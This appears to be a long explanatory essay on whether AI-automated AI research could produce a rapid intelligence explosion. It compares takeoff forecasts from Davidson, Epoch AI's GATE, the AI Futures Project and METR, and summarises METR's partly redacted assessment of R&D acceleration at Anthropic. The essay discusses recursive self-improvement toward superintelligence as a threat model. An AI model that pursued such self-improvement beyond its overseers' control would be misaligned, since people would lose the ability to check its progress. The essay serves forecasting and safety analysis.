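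Davidson answers with the historical record. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it has not. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, but it has two gaps. Leading companies increased their share of the world's chips over the same period, so their capacity for large experiments may have fallen less than the world's. And much of the software progress may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves.

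### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for this last possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, to compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models, and gives an early form of the transformer a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets.

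The second change whose benefit grew with scale was a better balance between model size and data. Developers following a 2020 formula made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the "Chinchilla" research of 2022 corrected this. The correction yields almost no gain in smaller runs but a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. The revised paper by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold, about half their earlier figure. The two changes make up 88% of the revised total on a logarithmic scale.

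Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions, helped by less than a factor of two each. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but models with all the changes were only 7.9 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was a third smaller than the separate gains implied. If future gains overlap as much, a company that needs 54 separate 10% improvements would have to find about 80.

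Progress looks much slower if training compute is held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to calculate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. For a model that always trained on 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer.

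During a software intelligence explosion, the largest training run would barely grow. Davidson concedes that if progress is half as fast when training compute stays constant, the estimate of *r* should be halved too, and that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. An *r* of 1.2 would become 0.6.

In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought discusses what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Suppose a company can use 10²⁸ FLOP a year for experiments. It could run one trial at 10²⁸, a thousand at 10²⁵, or a million at 10²². A million trials would give each of a million AI researchers one a year, about as large as the 2023 budgets that Gundlach and colleagues consider. But if an improvement shows up only above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company gets at most a thousand chances a year to find it, however many researchers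 it has.

It is less clear how many improvements are invisible in small trials. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, notes that the transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute. Researchers testing it at that scale would have noticed the improvement, though they could have badly underestimated its value at larger scales.

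Researchers limited to small experiments could more easily have missed or misjudged other ideas. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. Removing low-quality text from the training data seems to help small runs but may harm very large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

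The dependence on scale also gives some reason to expect *more* progress during an explosion. A company that has just built enormous data centres may be able to find many improvements that were useless at smaller scales and that human researchers would have had little time to look for. Forethought therefore concludes that the evidence could raise or lower the estimated chance of an explosion. The case for lowering it seems stronger, because it rests on measured gains, while the undiscovered improvements are hypothetical.

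But the measurements are weak support for a firm conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues worked with small models and extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on training data, which Ho suspects has been the main source of recent progress. Ho's best guess is that all software progress together cuts the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large, but better data might.

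The older estimates of *r* assumed a threefold rate, so they are several times too low if the tenfold rate is right, but too high if much of that progress came from larger training runs. Ho leans towards thinking compute is a strong bottleneck and gives about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year. Davidson is usually on the other side of this debate and generally more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, but gives an overlapping forecast of a 10–40% chance of five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

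### Getting more from the same chips

AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Suppose a third of a company's trials fail because of bugs in the code. If AI catches every bug in advance, the company gets 1.5 times as many useful trials. Suppose also that half of the trials will lead nowhere, and AI can recognise them halfway through. Stopping them at that point saves a quarter of the compute, for another factor of 1.33. If one trial in five repeats something already tried, avoiding repeats adds a factor of 1.25. In total, the company gets 2.5 times as many useful trials from the same chips.

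These gains stop once all the bugs are gone, but the gains from shrinking the trials have no such limit. If AI researchers could learn as much from trials a tenth of the size, the 2.5-fold gain would become 25-fold, and even smaller trials would increase it further. The total gain therefore depends heavily on whether small trials predict the results of large ones.

Choosing better experiments might help even more. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress, with no extra chips, if all its researchers were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. AI with better judgement than any person might do better still. AI can also know far more of what others have tried. According to *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, people often don't know whether an idea is new, because nobody can read every paper, blog post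 and internal record.

Some work needs few large experiments. Companies can write better tools for a finished model, speed up the code that runs it, or build new practice problems for it. Davidson argues that the production function treats research as limited by its weakest part, when a company needs just one of several approaches to succeed. But that approach has to produce enough progress. Better tools can make an existing model more useful without closing a 2,000-fold gap in effective training compute.

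The shortage is not obviously slowing anyone yet. METR assessed Anthropic and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Waiting for training runs

Each new generation of AI researchers also has to wait for a training run. If a large run takes three months, the company can train at most four generations a year, one after another. Even so, if software becomes eight times as efficient with each generation, four generations raise effective training compute 4,096-fold (8 × 8 × 8 × 8), which is enough to close a 2,000-fold gap in a year.

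The company can finish sooner by using part of each gain to shorten the next run, as Eth and Davidson suggest. Suppose it uses a factor of two to halve the length of the run and the remaining factor of four to make a better model:

| Generation | Length of run | Effective training compute, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 4-fold |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 16-fold |
| 3 | 11 days | 64-fold |
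| 4 | 6 days | 256-fold |
| 5 | 3 days | 1,024-fold |
| 6 | 1.4 days | 4,096-fold |

The six runs take about three months in total, instead of a year. However, the researchers have to find each eightfold gain in half the time the last one took. With an *r* of 3 and λ at 0.6, they could do so, because each gain would take about 44% as long as the one before. With an *r* of 1.2, each would take 81% as long, and the company would soon spend more time waiting for ideas than for training. Training time therefore slows an explosion but is unlikely to prevent one that would otherwise happen.

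A training run has a minimum length, though, because the model improves through small updates that each start from the result of the last. If a run needs a million updates and each takes at least a second, it lasts more than 11 days, no matter how many chips the company has. Only faster chips, better communication between them or a method that needs fewer updates can shorten it.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) extends this point from training runs to research as a whole. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a company goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a billion to two billion. Trammell finds this implausible because, at any moment, only so many researchers can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their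 results. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, notes and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the methods for dividing work improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An explosion therefore requires an *r* above one, but an *r* above one doesn't guarantee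 it.

Nobody has measured this rate, but a company could run an experiment to measure it today. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

### Running out of data and practice

Training also uses data, and today's models need far more of it than people do. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers whether a company could run short of data during an intelligence explosion, and distinguishes the amount of data from its quality and its coverage of different skills.

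Davidson is least worried about the amount of data. Researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, and software progress often reduces both the data and the compute needed for the same ability.

Data quality is harder to improve once AI passes human experts. Companies now get much of their best data from people. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its AI. No human experts can provide such examples for a superhuman system, so the AI has to produce better work than any in its training data, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers it can check. This worked for AlphaGo Zero in Go, but it takes more compute than copying an expert.

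Training data won't cover the new techniques that AI systems invent. Models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, and none of that material will exist for a replacement when AI systems first invent it. They may therefore match people at using old techniques but fall behind at using their own. They could write the missing tutorials themselves, but today's models learn less well from AI-written text than from a mixture that includes human writing.

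Davidson expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it, because they apply about equally at every step. If successive steps would have taken eight, four and two months, and each takes 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three months, so progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it doubled at each step, making the steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take twelve months and the acceleration would disappear. Davidson gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown, mainly that a better learning method would solve the coverage problem permanently. There is less reason to think that checking the quality of superhuman work will stay equally hard as the work gets further beyond what anyone understands.

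Data matters more for the last part of a takeoff, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at nearly all cognitive work. AI companies can watch their own research closely and test each result, but they have little data on most other jobs. AI can practise very quickly in simulations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. But the rules of chess are enough to simulate the game perfectly, and no one has a comparable simulation of running a hospital.

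Davidson answers that AI would first invent a way to learn from as little experience as people need, or less. Learning methods transfer well between tasks, although trained networks transfer poorly. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also handles images and sound. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from. Companies may refuse to share these records because rivals would benefit, but Davidson thinks AI firms could offer them a high price or an exclusive version of the resulting system. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

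Recording a thousand managers for four months would provide many examples of decisions, but no evidence about how those decisions turn out five years later. For work whose results take years to appear, AI could learn from old records or reason from theory, as people do. To become much better than the best people, it might have to wait for the results of its own decisions.

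## What do the full compute-based models predict?

The size of the compute gap, the returns to research and the supply of chips all affect one another. For example, better software makes AI more useful, and this attracts money for chips, which allow larger experiments. Forecasters have built simulations that combine these effects, and four are detailed enough to compare.

### Davidson's simulation

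Davidson uses a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model to estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. For each short period, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much AI speeds up software research, chip research and economic growth, and uses the results to start the next period.

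With his best guess for every setting, one run goes like this:

1. The largest training run starts at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and people do nearly all the research. The effort they put into software grows about 20% a year, and the effort they put into chip design about 4%.
2. AI becomes able to automate 6% of tasks, and investors "wake up" to its value. Companies quickly raise the share of the world's chips that they use for their largest run. World spending on AI computing starts to double every three years, and research effort grows 25% a year for software and 17% for chips.
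3. In about 2039 the largest run reaches the equivalent of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI can do 20% of tasks. Its help makes research 1.25 to 2 times as productive.
4. When AI can do half of all tasks, research is 2 to 8 times as productive. At three quarters, it is 4 to 64 times as productive.
5. In about 2044 the largest run reaches 10³⁶ FLOP, and AI can do everything.

The ranges in the third and fourth steps come from a simple argument. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work and output doubles. AI workers can also become far more numerous than the people they replaced. This raises output by up to another four times before the human tasks hold everything back. If AI can do a share *x* of tasks, then

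1/(1 − *x*) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1 − *x*)³

The gains from AI multiply the gains from human spending. If a company doubles its research effort and AI doubles what that effort achieves, the company gets four times as much research done. Davidson applies the same rule to the whole economy, where higher output pays for more chips. He also assumes that some tasks need machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI without any extra machinery would raise world output only about 6-fold, and progress in chip research about 100-fold.

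To allow for uncertainty, he ran the simulation 10,000 times with settings drawn from ranges he thought plausible. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, as full automation approaches.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

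Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. The doubling times for world output are probably too short, as Davidson acknowledges, because companies in the simulation adopt AI without delay.

With human investment alone, crossing his 10,000-fold gap takes about 8 years in a simple calculation and about 12 in the detailed simulation. If AI automates part of its own development, the simulated time falls to 5 years. The median of the 10,000 runs is lower, at 2.9 years, for two reasons. He redrew any combination of settings under which AI would already have automated more work than it actually had, which reduced the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In the middle 80% of runs, crossing the gap took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

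The step beyond human level gets less attention, but Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation by Davidson. Suppose 20,000 researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If ideas are 100 times harder to find by the time human-level AI arrives, the next doubling will take 4 million years of work. A company that had just trained such a system might be able to run 100 million copies of it. They would finish in two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly, but Davidson estimates it would take about a month.

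### What happens with other settings

When Davidson published the model, Kokotajlo suggested lowering the compute needed to train human-level AI from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. He also suggested raising the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, because Davidson had halved the figure that the data implied. In the resulting run, AI can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028, about 16 years earlier than with Davidson's best guesses.

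Davidson found that the training requirement affected takeoff speed more than any other setting, followed by the size of the gap. When he repeated the 10,000 runs with a typical requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

If the training requirement stays the same, narrowing the gap makes takeoff faster but *delays* human-level AI, because weaker systems start helping with research later. Someone who expects AI to be of little use until it is nearly human-level should therefore expect a later and more sudden takeoff.

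So far Kokotajlo's settings look better than Davidson's. METR estimates that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026 (discussed below), a range that includes Kokotajlo's 32%. But that estimate is an educated guess, and a model that is accurate for 2026 could still be wrong about later years.

Astral Codex Ten tried the interactive version of the model and found the explosion hard to eliminate. Most changes to the settings moved its date but not its shape. It disappeared if extra researchers hardly sped up research, or if work that AI couldn't do held back nearly everything else. It also disappeared with Davidson's full set of conservative settings, so the explosion depends on the settings.

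### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how fast investment grows, which Davidson set by hand. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, AI chips, and research on chips and software, to give people the most valuable consumption over time. More chips and better software let AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

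In the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), more training compute automates nothing new until it passes a threshold, after which every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until none are left. In Epoch AI's default settings, automation runs from about 10³⁰·⁵ to 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, a millionfold gap that is 100 times Davidson's. Using more compute at run time can make up for about 300 times less training compute. Chips get much more expensive if the planner tries to buy too many at once, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

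With median settings, GATE reaches full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. The simulation begins in 2025 with about 10% of tasks automated, so the transition takes about nine years. Epoch AI found that even with pessimistic assumptions about research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

The nine years depend on the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, because it knows that AI will eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Actual capital spending on AI was still approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, also report that the default settings predict economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

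They tried to make the model more realistic by adding three obstacles. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and people whose work AI takes over never move to other tasks. Adding the first two lowered initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, the model's economy still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

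These growth rates matter for takeoff because they occur early. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. If anything like that happened, AI companies would have far more money for chips well before they reached human-level AI, so a large gap would be less of an obstacle.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor close to full automation and beyond. The planner stops training new AI models once AI can do every human task, because GATE doesn't include any superhuman tasks. A software intelligence explosion is also practically impossible in GATE. According to Potlogea and Ho, software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%. GATE therefore can't represent a quick takeoff inside one company's data centres while the rest of the economy barely changes.

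As in Davidson's model, the most important settings are the training requirement and the gap. The returns to research on chips and software come next.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is designed to go further, all the way to superintelligence. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a version that treats two research skills separately, writing code and research taste. It has three stages:

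- The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can do all of a leading company's coding. The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.
- In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. AI can then do all the company's research.
- In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and, eventually, the limits of intelligence.

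The December version predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons. The group guessed how long a coding task such a system should be able to complete, then estimated how much effective compute it would need to complete tasks of that length.

After that, progress depends mainly on taste, which can keep speeding up research on the same chips. The group calls the extreme case a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

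At the group's median settings there is no such singularity, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In an older model, which the group built for its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months at the new rate and 17 months at the old one. The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about the rate, though. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the older model.

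Progress doesn't have to stop in the other runs, because the company's supply of chips keeps growing. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gave these chances of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

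Lifland raised the second figure much more than the first, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which takes longer to matter than its help with software. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards a faster takeoff, but he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

In the model most closely associated with fast takeoff, the probability of one was below 50%, even with three years allowed. The three years start at the Automated Coder, which comes before human level because it may still have poor research taste. The time remaining after a superhuman AI researcher arrives would be shorter.

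### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa of METR found that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, or numbers that users have to choose. Having so many parameters lets a model describe more of the world, but also makes it harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more likely to fit noise in the data. Kwa found that changing just one parameter could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

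This parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If every doubling takes one unit of progress, ten units bring ten doublings, and AI can do tasks about 1,000 times as long. If the first takes one unit and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than ten units, so ten units are enough for tasks of any length. The existing data cover too few doublings to distinguish these cases well, and Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the matter.

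Kwa's own model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Let *S* be software efficiency, *L* human research labour, *C* compute and *f* the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Then

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α *C*^ζ *S*^(1−β)

The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their effective labour is *L*/(1 − *f*). The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

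In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. By 2035, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start, and software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Most of the extra research comes from chips. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100, but in the middle of Kwa's ranges, where α is about 0.2, it multiplies research output by only about 2.6.

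Kwa's forecast stops before superintelligence, but its S-shaped curve implies a compute gap that can be compared with Davidson's. In the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 25-million-fold for AI to go from doing 20% of research tasks to doing 99%. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026 (fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute), this takes between six and seven years. The range runs from a gap of about 8,000-fold, which takes 3.5 years to close, to one of about 80 billion-fold, which takes almost ten.

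Kwa assumed that AI never does all the research, that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and that superhuman research taste plays no part. These assumptions slow the predicted progress. If AI did develop superhuman taste and got far more from each experiment, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts. But Kwa's equation also allows extra compute to raise research output without limit even if labour stays fixed, which speeds the predicted progress up.

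The AI Futures Project came to share some of Kwa's doubts. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people disagree strongly about how time horizons will grow and that this leads to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. One is based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, is based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

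The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2 times, the date would be about a year later, and moving it by 21 years would take a much larger error.

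After weighting all three methods and making their own adjustments, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. For takeoff, the main change was to account for the delay in training new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

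### How the four compare

| Model | Parameters | What AI speeds up | Result on speed | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 16 main, 50 additional | Software, chips and the economy | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years | Compute needed for human-level AI |
| *GATE* | Over 40 | The economy, which pays for chips and research | About 10% to 100% of all tasks in about 9 years | Compute needed for full automation, and the gap below it |
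| AI Futures Project | 33 | Software research | 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within 3 years | How fast research taste improves |
| METR | 8 | Software research | 20% to 99% of AI research tasks in 6 to 7 years (calculated above) | How much compute each further step of automation takes, and how fast ideas get harder to find |

The count for GATE comes from Epoch AI, which also says that some of GATE's optional features make the simulation especially unstable. The results can't simply be ranked by speed, because they cover different transitions. For instance, GATE includes physical work, while METR's figure covers only AI research.

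The models fairly consistently predict that AI will take several years to go from doing a modest share of research to doing nearly all of it, and that chips and human effort will supply much of the progress in that period. Only Davidson and the AI Futures Project model the further step to superintelligence. Davidson expects it to take less than a year, mainly because there would be so many AI workers. In the AI Futures Model, however, adding more AI workers soon stops helping, so a fast final step usually requires rapid improvement in research taste.

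### Objections to all four

All of these models use effective compute as their basic measure of progress. As the *GATE* paper acknowledges, this treats an improvement that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability the same as one that makes a new ability possible. It also leaves out physical limits on how many chips can work on one training run. The paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. That range includes the roughly 10³⁰ FLOP of actual compute that full automation takes in GATE's default settings, even after the maximum gains from software and run-time computation.

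According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a more basic objection, that a new kind of AI could make the compute calculations irrelevant. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump in ability around human level at about 6%. Partly for this reason, his own probability for a takeoff of less than a year is about ten percentage points higher than the one from his simulations.

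The modellers mainly defend their approach by arguing that compute has predicted progress better than anything else. The AI Futures Project thinks compute-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, and cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001. It also cites Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. The record is less impressive than it sounds, because none of these forecasts has come true yet, although Legg's may.

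A second problem is that the models fix in advance how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others, and their settings give very different results. If AI could do 90% of tasks and its labour were unlimited, output could rise up to 1,000-fold with Davidson's setting, about 350-fold with GATE's, 32-fold with the AI Futures Project's setting for coding and tenfold with METR's.

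The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, objects to keeping any such number constant. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff makes their work more valuable, but it may later supervise or replace them and make their work unnecessary. Potlogea and Ho reply that growth still accelerated in most of their simulations when they assumed much tighter bottlenecks. On the related question of how labour and compute combine, Kwa answers that the exact formula matters little because the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period covered by METR's model. This is a fair defence of a forecast that stops at 99% automation, but it wouldn't apply to the explosion afterwards, when the number of AI researchers could grow far more than 100-fold.

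The models' inputs are also largely matters of judgement. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and Kwa describes the choices in METR's model similarly. Astral Codex Ten warns that forecasters may adjust their settings, perhaps without noticing, until the answer matches what people around them already believe. It considers this less likely for Davidson's takeoff speed than for his dates, because there was no prevailing view about takeoff speed to match and his estimate of three years sounded strange.

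Modellers answer that people who forecast without a model are guessing too, and that a model at least lets others see the guesses and change them. They can also point to some agreement. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions mostly held with eight parameters instead of 33, and Lifland and colleagues were surprised that their three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement would be stronger support if the methods were independent, but Kwa took the parameter ranges partly from other forecasting models, and the same three people chose the settings for all three of Lifland and colleagues' methods.

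Testing the models against the past would be better, but there is little to test them against because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. Kwa gives this as the reason METR's model can't be checked against earlier years. In the few checks available, the models' details have matched reality poorly. GATE's planner spends many times what real investors do. Compute and software have both grown faster than Davidson expected, and when the AI Futures Project put newer figures into his model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

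The AI Futures Project's forecast moved in the other direction. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of those years came from correcting how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model had wrongly assumed that better software would not get harder to find, and it also contained a bug. New evidence about AI changed the forecast less than these corrections did. Even so, by August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

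That comparison covers only the years before takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's December post that he expected little new evidence about takeoff itself within a year, and that disputes about how to model it mattered more than the value of any one parameter.

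## Is AI research already accelerating, and what do the two sides conclude?

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much difference this made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

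### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

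The public part of the estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's method works out how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them private. Few models have taken both the private and the public tests, so nobody can compare AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's.

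The method works badly when models get nearly everything right, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's tests are approaching this point. By the formula, a model whose ability is 4 units above a test's difficulty scores 98.2% and one 5 units above scores 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

From October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other ways. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Given all its evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

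The estimate also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that view harder to defend.

For takeoff speed, how the pace rose matters more than its average over the year. The pace may have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there. If it instead climbed steadily from the old rate, it must have reached about 2.8 times that rate by October 2026 to give the same average. A feedback loop should produce a steady climb, while a single improvement in training methods could produce a jump. One year of scattered scores is not enough to tell which happened.

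### What METR could not publish

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at the company described "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

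*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the dispute over experiment compute, but the public can't check it because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included details of bottlenecks, forecasts and progress in algorithms. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

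This weakens the 80% figure most, since an index of test scores measures how fast models improve and not why. Two things support METR's estimate. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found what they were looking for. Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

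Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

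### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

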